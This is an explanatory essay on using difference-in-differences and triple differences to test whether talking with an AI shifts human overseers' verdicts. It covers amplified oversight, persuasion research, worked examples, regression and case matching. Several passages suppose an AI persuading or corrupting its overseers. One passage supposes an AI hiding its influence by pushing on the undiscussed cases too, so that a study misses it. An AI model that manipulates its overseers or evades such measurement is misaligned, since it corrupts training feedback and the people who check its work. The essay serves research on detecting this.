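# Difference-in-differences tests of whether AI exposure changes human overseers' verdicts

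## Why overseers' verdicts are tested for AI influence, and how difference-in-differences works

Difference-in-differences is a statistical method for estimating the effect of an event or treatment. An analyst takes the change in a group that went through it and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that did not. Economists have long used the method to study laws that one state passes and its neighbour does not. It also suits the newer question of whether people who judge the work of AI systems judge it differently after talking with an AI.

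An overseer is a person who reads an AI system's answer, or reviews an action the system has taken or proposes to take, and records a verdict, such as acceptable or unacceptable, or a score. Some verdicts decide whether an AI agent may go ahead with a step, and others are used to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer then trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If the raters' standards drift, training carries the change into the model and affects everyone who uses it.

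### Amplified oversight

Overseers increasingly need help judging AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. It gives the example of grading a move by the Go program AlphaGo, which may be excellent for reasons the grader cannot see. The paper proposes amplified oversight, which means using AI systems to help the human who judges AI. The goal is feedback as good as the overseer would give if they understood all the reasons behind the AI's output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision.

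One version is debate, in which two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge. Shah and colleagues also give the example of an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A second AI that specialises in finding flaws could direct the overseer to a few lines, and the overseer would only have to decide whether those lines contain a flaw.

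Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, involves the AI more closely in its own oversight. A human splits a hard question into easier ones, has the AI answer those, and combines the answers. The combined answers then help train a stronger version of the AI. At first the human is more capable than the AI and can manage without it. Later, in Christiano's picture, the AI being trained becomes an assistant that makes its overseer more competent. An overseer could therefore spend much of the training period in conversation with the system whose work they are grading.

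All of this depends on the human judging the small pieces correctly. Shah and colleagues concede that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest modelling the bias and correcting for it. That could work if the bias is stable, but a correction fitted to last year's verdicts will be off if the AI's help has since changed how the overseers judge.

### The human safety problem

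Wei Dai described this worry in two December 2018 posts, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs that are unlike their training data or that an adversary has chosen to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust, and called the resulting failures human safety problems. A well-meaning AI could cause one by accident if, when asked for help with a moral question, it gave a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. An AI working for someone else could cause one deliberately. Dai thought the attacker would have the easier task, because it is simple to check whether a person has adopted a view, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

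Some readers thought the analogy was weaker than it looks, because people can also reason slowly and explicitly, and so notice when a snap judgement is wrong. Dai granted that slow reasoning and snap judgement check each other, but replied that they can also err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, and doubted that this safeguard would hold against something much more persuasive than humans. Christiano agreed that people judge some inputs badly. He disagreed with Dai mostly about how much effort the problem deserved relative to others.

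In 2018, skilled AI persuaders were still hypothetical. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four preregistered experiments in which people held text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader, and the AI was more persuasive than the human experts. The participants were not overseers, so the result is evidence about AI's effect on people in general, but its effect on trained raters at work remains an open question.

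There is more direct evidence about raters, though the effect is milder. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences with various kinds of AI help. On a set of sentences where the AI assistant had low confidence, raters who saw its reasoning and judgements did worse than unaided raters when the assistant was wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence scored 64.0% on those sentences, against 61.5% for unaided raters, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. This is over-reliance on help that is on the screen while the rater decides. Dai also worries about changes in the overseer that last after the conversation ends.

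AI may change overseers' verdicts without persuading them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who approve one agent request after another stop reading them closely, and people who see an AI's answer before forming their own tend to agree with it. The weakened verdicts may then become training data for the system. This is a position paper that draws much of its support from older research on automation, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't measure how much any group of overseers' verdicts have changed.

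A changed verdict may be an improvement. An overseer who approves a piece of medical advice, and then learns from an AI that it omits a dangerous drug interaction, should change the verdict. A change is corruption if the overseer would reject it on full information and reflection, and learning if they would endorse it. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell consider a similar standard, which defines the right answer as the one a person would give with their biases pointed out, access to all the world's knowledge and as long as they liked to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell doubt that it is well defined for actual humans, and nobody can observe it directly, so a shift in verdicts does not by itself show whether the overseer was corrupted or learned something.

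Irving and Askell argued more broadly that such questions need experiments on people. On their account, debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who will give up a bias once it is exposed ends up judging better than they could alone, while one who welcomes arguments that confirm the bias ends up judging worse. A threshold of ability may separate these outcomes, and theory cannot determine which side of it people are on. In 2019, AI systems could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that humans play the debaters. AI systems can now hold such debates. Irving and Askell's main question was whether people are good enough judges, but a judge who passes that test may still change within months.

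### Why asking, or measuring twice, is not enough

People's opinions of an AI can overstate or understate its effect on their decisions, so a questionnaire, though the easiest test, is not enough to show whether the AI influenced them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalised AI assistants, cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI advice, but relied on it just as much. The paper therefore records people's opinion of the AI, their awareness of its influence, and the actual change in their decisions as separate outcomes. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither AI nor human advice changed how they split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Overseers may also fail to notice that an AI has influenced them.

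So a study has to look at the verdicts themselves. It can record them before and after the overseers talk with the AI, but verdicts also change for other reasons. A scandal in the news can make a whole team stricter about medical advice overnight. Practice makes people more accurate, and fatigue makes them careless.

These movements can be large. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, the accuracy of raters working without AI help rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the last. A manager who had introduced an AI assistant between those dates and compared only accuracy before and after could have credited the assistant with all 7.6 points. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise to practice. Practice may not be the whole explanation, since some people in the same pool had worked with AI help in the waves between and may have learned from it. When Jain and colleagues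 compared forms of assistance, they ran a new unaided group at the same time, because performance can vary with the time of day or week as well as with practice.

### Counterfactuals and the basic calculation

A before-and-after comparison lacks the counterfactual, which is the verdicts the same overseers would have given on the same date without the AI. Let $Y(1)$ be an overseer's verdict on a case after exposure, meaning contact with an AI that discusses cases with them, and let $Y(0)$ be the verdict the same overseer would have given at that moment without exposure. The effect of exposure on that verdict is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Researchers cannot observe both terms, because the overseer either talked with the AI or did not. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, use a fuller notation in which a decision depends on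 the person's whole history of assistance up to that date. This matters because an overseer's tenth conversation with an AI may affect them differently from their first.

Difference-in-differences estimates the missing term, on average, from other people's verdicts. Suppose two groups of overseers judge the same cases on two dates. Between the dates, one group discusses some of the cases with an AI, and the other group, the control overseers, does not. On each discussed case the AI argues for a particular verdict, its lean, and the study counts how often overseers' verdicts agree with that lean. Counting "acceptable" verdicts instead could hide the effect entirely. If the AI argued for "acceptable" on half the discussed cases and "unacceptable" on the rest, and was equally persuasive on both, the changes in the count would cancel out.

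| Agreement with the AI's lean, discussed cases | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed overseers | 50% | 64% | +14 points |
| Control overseers | 50% | 52% | +2 points |

The controls never discussed these cases with the AI, yet their agreement with its lean rose by 2 points. Something other than exposure moved them, perhaps practice or the news. The estimate removes that movement from the exposed group's change:

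$$(64 - 50) - (52 - 50) = 14 - 2 = 12 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The same calculation also estimates the counterfactual, which is where the exposed overseers would have finished without AI exposure. They began at 50% and would have finished at 52% if they had changed as much as the controls did. They finished at 64%, which is 12 points higher.

Comparing the two groups only on the second date would also give 12 points here, but only because both started at 50%. If the controls had instead started at 45% and risen to 47%, that comparison would give 17 points, 5 of which were there before anyone was exposed to the AI. Subtracting each group's starting level removes lasting differences between the groups, such as one team being stricter than another.

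Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without exposure, which is called the parallel trends assumption. If the exposed overseers would have risen by 5 points anyway, because they were newer to the work and still learning it, the true effect is 9 points and the estimate of 12 is 3 points too high.

Studies add undiscussed cases, comparable ones that the AI did not discuss with the exposed overseers, to account for other changes that affect only those overseers. Suppose the exposed team got a new manager between the two dates, who told them to be more lenient. The control overseers never heard the instruction, so subtracting the change in their verdicts would leave its effect in the estimate. The instruction would also affect the exposed overseers' verdicts on undiscussed cases, and if it affected both kinds of case equally, a second subtraction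 using those verdicts would remove its effect (the full calculation is the triple difference). However, the AI's influence may also spread to cases it never mentioned, and the second subtraction would then remove some of the effect the study is trying to measure.

### What researchers have run so far

A brief search of preprints found no study that had run this whole design on overseers of AI systems, though one may exist. Some studies have used parts of it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had 53 people rate moral scenarios, then discuss four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with a control agent. Ratings changed only for the first four, and the shift was still there two weeks later. But the study had no unexposed group, so the control ratings may have stayed stable because nothing else was moving them, or because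 spillover from the steering chatbot cancelled an ordinary drift in the opposite direction. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also had each participant do some tasks after an AI conversation and some without one, but had no group that never met the AI. The lottery experiment did have such a group, since it randomly assigned some participants to talk with no one, but everyone faced a single decision, so there was no undiscussed case to compare it with.

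Research on AI advice in general has paid little attention to whether it changes people lastingly. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that 51 (18.6%) examined how people's behaviour adapts over repeated exposure. They propose a design for studying this adaptation, in which some decision-makers always have assistance, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. One quantity it estimates, the skilling effect, compares outcomes when people decide alone after a period of assistance with outcomes when they never had any. This is close to the effect an AI has on an overseer's verdicts in cases it never discussed. Their framework is for tools that give a single recommendation and do not change during the trial. They say this excludes many large language models, but they expect the same concepts to apply.

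## The effects to estimate and how to calculate them

An AI can change an overseer's verdict on a case without mentioning that case. Suppose an overseer and an AI discuss a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen, and the AI persuades the overseer that a medical answer can pass even if it leaves out rare side effects. A week later, the overseer passes an answer about antihistamines, which the AI never mentioned, that they would previously have failed. The notation $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ records only whether the overseer had contact with an AI, so it does not distinguish this verdict from the verdict on the ibuprofen answer.

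### Concentrated, generalized and total effects

A fuller notation attaches two labels to each verdict. Let $Y(e,d)$ equal 1 if the overseer's verdict on a case agrees with the AI's lean, and 0 if it does not. The label $e$ is 1 if the overseer talks with the AI at all, and $d$ is 1 if they talk about this particular case. Each case then has three potential verdicts: $Y(1,1)$ if the AI discusses it, $Y(1,0)$ if the AI discusses only other cases, and $Y(0,0)$ if the overseer never meets the AI. There is no $Y(0,1)$, because an AI cannot discuss a case with someone it never talks to. Writing $E$ for the average over overseers and cases, the three effects are

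$$\text{concentrated} = E[Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)]$$

$$\text{generalized} = E[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)]$$

$$\text{total} = E[Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)]$$

Adding the concentrated and generalized effects cancels $Y(1,0)$ and leaves the total effect. The total is smaller than the concentrated effect if the generalized effect is negative, as could happen if overseers resent the AI's arguments and start resisting its general outlook.

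These effects are averages, so changes in opposite directions offset each other. Wang and Baiocchi call a decision yielding if the person follows the AI's recommendation only when they see it, and contrarian if they would have made the recommended decision alone but reject it once the AI recommends it. A total effect of 12 percentage points could mean that 12% of verdicts are yielding and none are contrarian, or that 20% are yielding and 8% are contrarian. Wang and Baiocchi assume there are no contrarian decisions when they estimate effects on the yielding ones. That is a strong assumption for overseers, because some may react against advice.

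The notation is also a simplification, because an overseer's verdict could depend on exactly which other cases the AI discussed. Even a bank of 40 cases allows more than a trillion different lists of discussed cases, too many for any study to estimate an effect for each.

Epidemiologists met the same problem in vaccine trials, since a vaccinated person may also protect people they would have infected. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* describes two populations, one where some people receive the vaccine and one where nobody does. The direct effect compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people in the first population. The indirect effect, or spillover, compares unvaccinated people in the first population with people in the second. The total effect compares vaccinated people in the first population with people in the second.

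Hudgens and Halloran set out these effects in 2008 and gave a way to estimate them, which *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) summarises. Researchers randomly assign different treatment rates to groups, then randomly choose which members of each group to treat. They commonly assume that only the share of people treated in a group matters, not who they are.

In a study of overseers, each overseer's caseload corresponds to a population in Hudgens and Halloran's vaccine setting, each case to a person, and a discussion to a dose of vaccine. The concentrated effect is then their direct effect, and the generalized effect is their indirect effect. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016), on household experiments, uses the same arithmetic, in which the direct effect equals the primary effect (another name for the total effect) minus the spillover effect.

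The assumption about shares is harder to defend for cases than for vaccine doses. A conversation about drug warnings may change how an overseer judges every medical answer, while one about an odd line of code affects no other verdict. A study can still report an average over the lists it might have drawn, but the generalized effect could change with the case bank or the number of discussions.

### Recording the lean

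All three effects are about agreement with the AI's lean, so researchers need to know that lean for every case, including those the AI will never discuss. For simpler tools, Wang and Baiocchi describe the usual solution, which they call silent deployment. The tool produces a recommendation for every decision, and the researchers record it even when the decision-maker doesn't see it.

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided at a first court hearing whether to release each arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. An algorithm produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen subset. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when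 the judge had, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0.

By Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, the judge demanded cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it. The recommendations pushed some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it, and these changes almost cancelled out. Comparing only the overall rates would have missed them.

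A conversational AI has no single output to log, so researchers have to construct its lean on each case. One way is to fix the model version, ask it several times to assess each case in the bank, and record the verdict it argues for most often. If it argues for "acceptable" about as often as "unacceptable", the case has no usable lean and researchers should remove it from the bank. They should do all this before deciding which cases the AI will discuss, so that they construct the leans for both lists in the same way.

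Reading the AI's lean from the conversations afterwards would be easier, but it would bias the result because chatbots often give in to the person they are talking to. If an overseer insists that an answer is unacceptable and the AI comes to agree, the transcript shows the AI arguing for "unacceptable", and the overseer's unchanged verdict counts as agreement with the AI. Undiscussed cases have no transcript, so they would not have this bias. The AI would therefore appear to have an effect concentrated in the discussed cases, even if no overseer had changed their mind.

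For a similar reason, researchers should keep the conversations in which the AI abandoned its recorded lean. The AI probably does this most often with overseers who have firm opinions, so removing those conversations would leave a sample of people who are easier to persuade. If they are kept, the result estimates the effect of discussing a case with this AI, whether or not the AI maintains its lean.

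### The worked study

The table adds the undiscussed cases to the invented study. For the controls, the "discussed list" is the set of cases that the exposed overseers discussed.

| Agreement with the AI's lean | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed overseers, discussed list | 50% | 64% | +14 points |
| Exposed overseers, undiscussed list | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| Control overseers, discussed list | 50% | 52% | +2 points |
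| Control overseers, undiscussed list | 50% | 51% | +1 point |

The total effect is the difference-in-differences on the discussed list, and the generalized effect is the same calculation on the undiscussed list:

$$\text{total} = 14 - 2 = 12$$

$$\text{generalized} = 5 - 1 = 4$$

The concentrated effect is a triple difference. It takes the gap between the two lists among exposed overseers and subtracts the gap among controls:

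$$\text{concentrated} = (14 - 5) - (2 - 1) = 9 - 1 = 8$$

Subtracting the generalized effect from the total gives the same 8 points, since $(14 - 2) - (5 - 1)$ only rearranges the terms.

Agreement on the discussed cases rose from 50% to 64%. Without any AI, it would have reached 52%, as it did among the controls. If the AI had discussed other cases but not these, agreement would have been 4 points higher, at 56%, because of the generalized effect. Discussing these cases added the remaining 8 points.

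The 56% is an inference that depends on the generalized effect being the same on discussed and undiscussed cases, though the study measures it only on undiscussed ones. Suppose the discussed list is mostly medical and the undiscussed list is mostly computer code. If the general lessons the overseers learned were about medicine, they might have raised agreement on the medical cases by 7 points even if nobody had discussed those cases. The concentrated effect would then be 5 points, and the triple difference of 8 would be too high. Drawing both lists at random from one bank of cases makes the generalized effect the same on both, on average.

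The effect on an overseer's whole output depends on how many of their cases the AI discusses. Hudgens and Halloran's overall effect, which averages over everyone in a treated group, measures this. If the AI discusses a tenth of the cases an overseer judges, average agreement with its lean rises by

$$0.1 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.8 \text{ points.}$$

Only 0.8 of those points come from the concentrated effect. So although the concentrated effect is twice as large as the generalized effect on any discussed case, the generalized effect would account for most of the change in the verdicts used to train a model. This assumes that the generalized effect stays at 4 points when the AI discusses a tenth of the cases. It could well be smaller if the AI discusses fewer cases than it did in the study.

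### The same calculation as a regression

Analysts usually obtain these numbers from a regression, which can also supply standard errors. Each row of the data is one overseer's pair of verdicts on one case. The outcome $\Delta Y$ is 1 if the verdict moved from disagreeing with the lean to agreeing with it, $-1$ if it moved the other way, and 0 if it stayed the same. Let $E$ be 1 for exposed overseers and $L$ be 1 for cases on the discussed list. The regression is

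$$\Delta Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E + \beta_2 L + \beta_3 (E \times L) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Putting in zeros and ones gives the average change in each of the four rows of the table, here in percentage points:

- Controls, undiscussed list: $\beta_0 = 1$
- Exposed overseers, undiscussed list: $\beta_0 + \beta_1 = 5$, so $\beta_1 = 4$
- Controls, discussed list: $\beta_0 + \beta_2 = 2$, so $\beta_2 = 1$
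- Exposed overseers, discussed list: $\beta_0 + \beta_1 + \beta_2 + \beta_3 = 14$, so $\beta_3 = 8$

The coefficient on exposure, $\beta_1$, is the generalized effect, and the coefficient on the product, $\beta_3$, is the concentrated effect. The total effect is not in the output, so the analyst has to add $\beta_1$ and $\beta_3$, which gives 12.

Hsieh (2026), in *Stacked Triple Differences*, proves that a regression of this form always returns exactly these differences between averages. It has four coefficients for four average changes, so it fits them exactly without assuming any shape for the relationship. Interpreting the coefficients as effects of the AI does require assumptions. The main one for $\beta_3$ is that, without exposure, the difference in average change between the lists would have been the same in both groups.

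Economists usually interpret $\beta_1$ differently. In one of Hsieh's examples, only some American states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The expansion made adults with low incomes in those states eligible, but not adults with higher incomes. Hsieh assumes that it had no effect on the ineligible adults. Any extra change among them must then come from something else happening in their state, and the triple difference rightly removes it. An economist who made the same assumption about the invented study would dismiss the 4 points as background and report 8 points as the AI's whole effect on the discussed cases.

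The verdicts alone cannot show whether the AI or the new manager caused the 4-point change. The manager's call for leniency could have produced it if the AI leaned toward "acceptable" on most cases. The triple difference would be 8 points either way, but the generalized effect would be 0 and the total 8 if the manager was responsible, compared with 4 and 12 if the AI was.

The regression needs more care when teams start using the AI at different times. Suppose one team starts in January, and its agreement with the lean rises by 4 points a month for three months. Another team starts in February, and its agreement also rises by 4 points that month. Comparing the two teams' changes in February gives an effect of zero, although the AI is influencing both. Researchers often pool all the dates into one regression, which can include such comparisons without their noticing. Hsieh avoids this by building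 a separate four-way comparison for each starting date, using only controls who stay unexposed throughout, and then averaging the results. When Hsieh applied this method to a study of vaccines paid for by Gavi, an international vaccine fund, the estimated fall in child deaths shrank by about a third.

### What each estimate needs

If researchers choose the discussed cases at random, they can estimate the concentrated effect from exposed overseers alone. The two lists then differ only by chance, and both sets of verdicts come from the same people, who had the same managers and read the same news. In the invented study, this estimate is $14 - 5 = 9$ points. The triple difference is 8 because, judging by the controls' verdicts, the discussed list would have risen by 1 point more than the undiscussed list without any AI. Such chance differences average out over many random draws, so the simpler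 estimate is not biased, but controls can correct for the difference in the study's own draw. Researchers can also reduce the chance difference by drawing a new list for each exposed overseer.

If the discussed cases were not chosen at random, estimating even the concentrated effect requires controls. For example, overseers might take their hardest cases to the AI, and verdicts on hard cases may change more over time whether or not anyone discusses them.

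Estimating the generalized and total effects always requires control overseers. Agreement on the undiscussed list rose by 5 points among exposed overseers, but researchers cannot tell from those overseers' verdicts alone how much of the rise would have happened anyway. Randomising the cases does not solve this, because exposed overseers have talked with the AI whichever list they are judging. Researchers can instead randomise which individual overseers meet the AI, so that a group-wide change such as the new manager is no more likely in one group than in the other. Randomising two whole teams would not provide this protection.

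### Why randomising cases misses the total effect

The Dane County trial randomised cases, not people. Its one judge saw the algorithm's recommendation on even-numbered cases but not on odd-numbered ones, so the 5.6-point difference corresponds to the concentrated effect. The trial could not show whether seeing those recommendations also changed how the judge decided the odd-numbered cases, because it had no unexposed judge for comparison.

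Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, work out how far a trial that randomises cases can misestimate the effect of giving advice on every case. In one of their models, judges pay more attention to an algorithm the more often they see it. Suppose that in 30% of cases the algorithm advises detention when the judge would otherwise release, and that in the rest the two agree. Suppose too that the share of conflicting advice the judge follows rises steadily from 30% at first to 70% when advice appears on every case. In a trial that shows advice on half the cases, the judge follows 50% of the conflicting advice, so detention rises by $0.5 \times 0.3$, or 15 points, in the cases with advice. With advice on every case, the judge follows 70% of it and detention rises by 21 points. The trial's estimate is therefore 6 points below the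 effect of showing advice on every case.

Randomising cases can also overestimate the effect of giving advice on every case. This happens in another of Raji and Liu's models, where judges can act on only so many high-risk warnings and pay less attention to each as the number of warnings grows. Raji and Liu also simulated judges using the Dane County data, and found that changing who saw the recommendations could change the estimated effect on decisions about non-white women as much as tenfold, while the estimate for white men hardly changed. The simulated judges follow the models' assumptions, so these results show how large the error could be but don't measure its actual size in Dane County.

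An earlier analysis of the trial tested whether recommendations on some cases affected decisions on others, and found no significant evidence that they did. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected a judge's response to the share of cases with recommendations. It shuffled the order of the cases with and without recommendations, but that share stayed the same under every shuffle. If the judge responds to the share, the shuffled data look just like the real data. The same objection would apply to a study of overseers that looked for a generalized effect by testing whether verdicts on undiscussed cases depend on what the AI discussed just before them.

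Wang and Baiocchi's global effect is the difference between assisting a person on every decision and never assisting them. They prove more generally that a trial that randomises single decisions gives a biased estimate of this effect if each person makes at least two decisions and outcomes steadily rise or fall with the number of earlier decisions on which the person had assistance. In one of their examples, people rely on an algorithm more as they use it. If the algorithm is right 75% of the time, half the decisions have assistance, and long use adds 20 percentage points to the chance that people follow it, a long trial understates the algorithm's benefit to accuracy by 5 percentage points.

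In that example, people decide cases without the algorithm as they always did. In the invented study, the verdicts on undiscussed cases have changed too, which adds another source of error. Comparing discussed with undiscussed cases gives 8 or 9 points, but the AI's total effect on the discussed cases is 12 points.

Of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review, 52 randomised single decisions. The count of 51 that examined repeated use depends partly on judgement, because an AI tool made the initial classifications and Wang corrected 36 of them.

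### Effects that build up over time

Wang and Baiocchi define three effects besides the global one. The immediate effect is how assistance changes a person's decisions the first time they receive it. The habituation effect is the difference between the assisted decisions of a person who has had assistance all along and those of a person who has never had it before. The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. The skilling effect is how a period of assistance changes the decisions a person later makes alone.

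The global effect is closest to the total effect, and the skilling effect is closest to the generalized effect. Subtracting the skilling effect from the global effect leaves the difference that assistance on the present decision makes to someone already used to assistance, which corresponds to the concentrated effect. The match is only approximate, because the global effect assumes assistance on every decision, while overseers in the invented study discuss only some cases with the AI. Wang and Baiocchi's decision-makers also see the recommendation when they decide, but an overseer may give the second verdict days after the conversation, with no AI present.

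Their outcome is different as well. It can be whether a decision was correct or how a patient fared, whereas the invented study counts agreement with the lean. In the simplest case, where people are equally likely to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong, the two are linked by

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (2 \times \text{AI's accuracy} - 1) \times \text{change in agreement.}$$

A 12-point rise in agreement with an AI that is right 75% of the time would make verdicts 6 points more accurate. If the AI were right half the time, the same rise would leave accuracy unchanged, and if it were right 40% of the time, accuracy would fall by 2.4 points.

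Habituation may affect only the cases an overseer discusses with the AI. An overseer might trust the AI more with each conversation, and so defer to it more readily on the cases they discuss, but judge every other case as before. The generalized effect would then be zero, and the influence of earlier conversations on later verdicts would appear in the concentrated effect. The invented study cannot separate the effect of this growing trust from the effect that a single first conversation would have had.

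Wang and Baiocchi's staggered design, which they call a stepped double wedge, can estimate both the immediate effect of assistance and the skilling effect. At each date, researchers estimate the immediate effect by comparing people who have just gained assistance with people who have not yet had any. They estimate the skilling effect by comparing people who have just lost assistance with that same group. People who lose assistance decide alone for the rest of the trial, so researchers could also see whether the skilling effect fades, although Wang and Baiocchi's own estimates use only the first decision after assistance stops.

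The drawback of this design is that it needs many people. In simulations of growing reliance, it estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising single decisions only with more than about 175 people when the effect of past use was strong, and more than about 3,680 when it was weak. The median trial in the review had 89. When few people are available, Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering a simpler trial in which some people always have assistance and the rest never do. That trial alone cannot estimate the skilling effect, because the assisted people never decide without assistance. A study of overseers avoids this problem by leaving some cases undiscussed. With a few dozen overseers, it is probably better to randomly assign each one to the exposed or control group and randomly select the cases to discuss, although the study then cannot estimate how much of the effect came from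 the first conversation.

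## Choosing and matching the cases

A single random draw from a bank of a few dozen cases can produce two very different lists, for example by putting most of the hard medical cases on one of them. Researchers can prevent most such imbalances by preparing the bank so that every possible draw gives two similar lists.

### From case bank to random draw

The cases should come from the overseers' ordinary work, because people may treat puzzles written for an experiment differently. Every overseer needs to see identical text on both dates, and nobody in the study should have judged the cases before or discussed them with an AI. It makes sense to collect perhaps twice as many cases as the study needs, since a pilot will rule many out.

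In the pilot, a separate group of overseers judges all the cases without AI help, mainly to find out how much overseers disagree about each case. This group then takes no further part. If 95% of pilot verdicts match the AI's lean, agreement can rise by at most 5 percentage points. When a case splits the pilot group evenly, agreement can move in either direction, but overseers are also more likely to change their minds about it unprompted, which adds noise. Keeping the cases where between a quarter and three quarters of pilot verdicts match the lean is probably a fair compromise. If the pilot group judges everything twice, a few weeks apart, researchers also get an early estimate of the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that differ when the same person judges the same case again with no intervention.

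The time the pilot group spends on each case and its ratings of difficulty measure difficulty better than disagreement in its verdicts does, because overseers may split quickly over a joke in poor taste or agree after an hour's work on a piece of code. The ratings should not come from the exposed overseers after their conversations, since a case may seem easier once an AI has explained it. Zeldow and Hatfield (2021), in *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*, warn against matching on anything the treatment could have changed.

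Researchers then pair cases that are similar in topic, difficulty and stakes, meaning the harm a wrong verdict could do. An overseer who would reconsider a restaurant recommendation may be more stubborn about a drug dose. The two cases should also have the same lean and the same first verdict from the overseer, so that both lists start at the same level of agreement and a general move towards leniency shifts both members of a pair in the same direction. If all overseers share one set of pairs, researchers have to match on the pilot group's verdicts instead of each overseer's own. A small bank won't supply close matches on everything, so researchers should probably prioritise topic and first verdict.

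Finally, the AI discusses one case from each pair, chosen by coin toss. In a bank of 40 cases, an unrestricted draw of 20 could produce any of about 138 billion lists, some of them badly lopsided. Tossing a coin for each of the 20 pairs limits this to just over a million lists, each with exactly one case from every pair. The leans and first verdicts should both be recorded before the draw, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the lists.

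Researchers should tell the AI only about the cases it will discuss. If it also had the list of undiscussed cases, it could mention them in passing or favour general arguments that bear on them. An AI trying to hide its influence could push equally hard on both lists, and the concentrated effect would vanish even though the total effect was large. For the same reason, researchers should record the leans in separate sessions that share no memory with the conversations.

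Overseers have seen all the cases, so some will bring up one from the undiscussed list. Researchers can find these slips in the transcripts, but should keep each case on the list to which it was randomly assigned. An overseer who raises an extra case is probably already having second thoughts about it, so moving it to the discussed list would credit the AI with a change that had begun before the discussion.

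Control overseers need a "discussed" list too, although they discuss nothing. In the invented study, they share the exposed overseers' list. If each exposed overseer has their own pairs and their own draw, researchers should pair each control's cases by the same rule and toss a coin for them too. This sham draw is essential if anything other than chance affects which cases are picked. Otherwise it makes little difference, because a control's verdicts on the two lists should change by the same amount on average.

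### When the AI or the overseer picks the cases

In ordinary use, the cases that overseers and the AI discuss are not chosen at random. Overseers ask about the cases that trouble them, and an assistant that reviews verdicts will mostly bring up the ones it disputes. Suppose the AI discusses every case where the overseer's first verdict disagreed with its lean, and no others. Suppose also that the conversations have no effect and that the flip rate is 20%. Measured flip rates vary, but 20% keeps the arithmetic simple.

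| No AI effect, 20% flip rate | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed cases (first verdict disagreed) | 0% | 20% | +20 points |
| Undiscussed cases (first verdict agreed) | 100% | 80% | −20 points |

Agreement on the discussed cases starts at 0% by construction, so it can only rise. If half the first verdicts agreed with the lean, agreement across the whole bank is 50% on both dates. Yet comparing the lists gives a concentrated effect of 40 points, five times the 8 points in the invented study. The cause is regression to the mean. Cases selected for an extreme first measurement include some that were extreme by chance, and these tend to move back towards the average next time.

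Controls can remove the false effect if the same rule selects their cases. Each control's discussed list then contains every case where that control's own first verdict disagreed with the lean. Agreement on these cases also rises from 0% to 20%, so subtracting one change from the other leaves zero. Giving controls an exposed overseer's list of disagreements wouldn't work, because the controls will have initially agreed with the lean on many of those cases. If their agreement began at 50%, their flips in the two directions would cancel out, and the full 20 points would stay in the estimate.

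The correction also assumes that controls flip as often as exposed overseers would have without the AI. If exposed overseers would have flipped 20% of the time but controls flip only 14%, a false effect of 6 percentage points remains. The rule for selecting cases can use only information that exists for both groups. Researchers can apply "every case where the first verdict disagreed" to controls, but not "whatever the overseer chose to raise", because controls never make that choice.

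One remedy is to ask every overseer, before anyone knows who will talk to the AI, to nominate the cases they would most like to discuss. Researchers then pair the nominated cases and randomly draw one from each pair for discussion with the AI. That way, the study still covers the cases people would bring to an AI in practice.

Another remedy is to collect two verdicts on every case before exposure, using the first to select cases and the second as the baseline. With a 20% flip rate, agreement on the selected cases would already be about 20% at baseline, so most of the regression to the mean would have happened before exposure.

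### Matching cases that nobody randomised

When researchers have only the logs of past conversations, they can try matching, which means pairing each discussed case with a similar undiscussed one and dropping the cases that have no partner. The result depends heavily on which features they match on.

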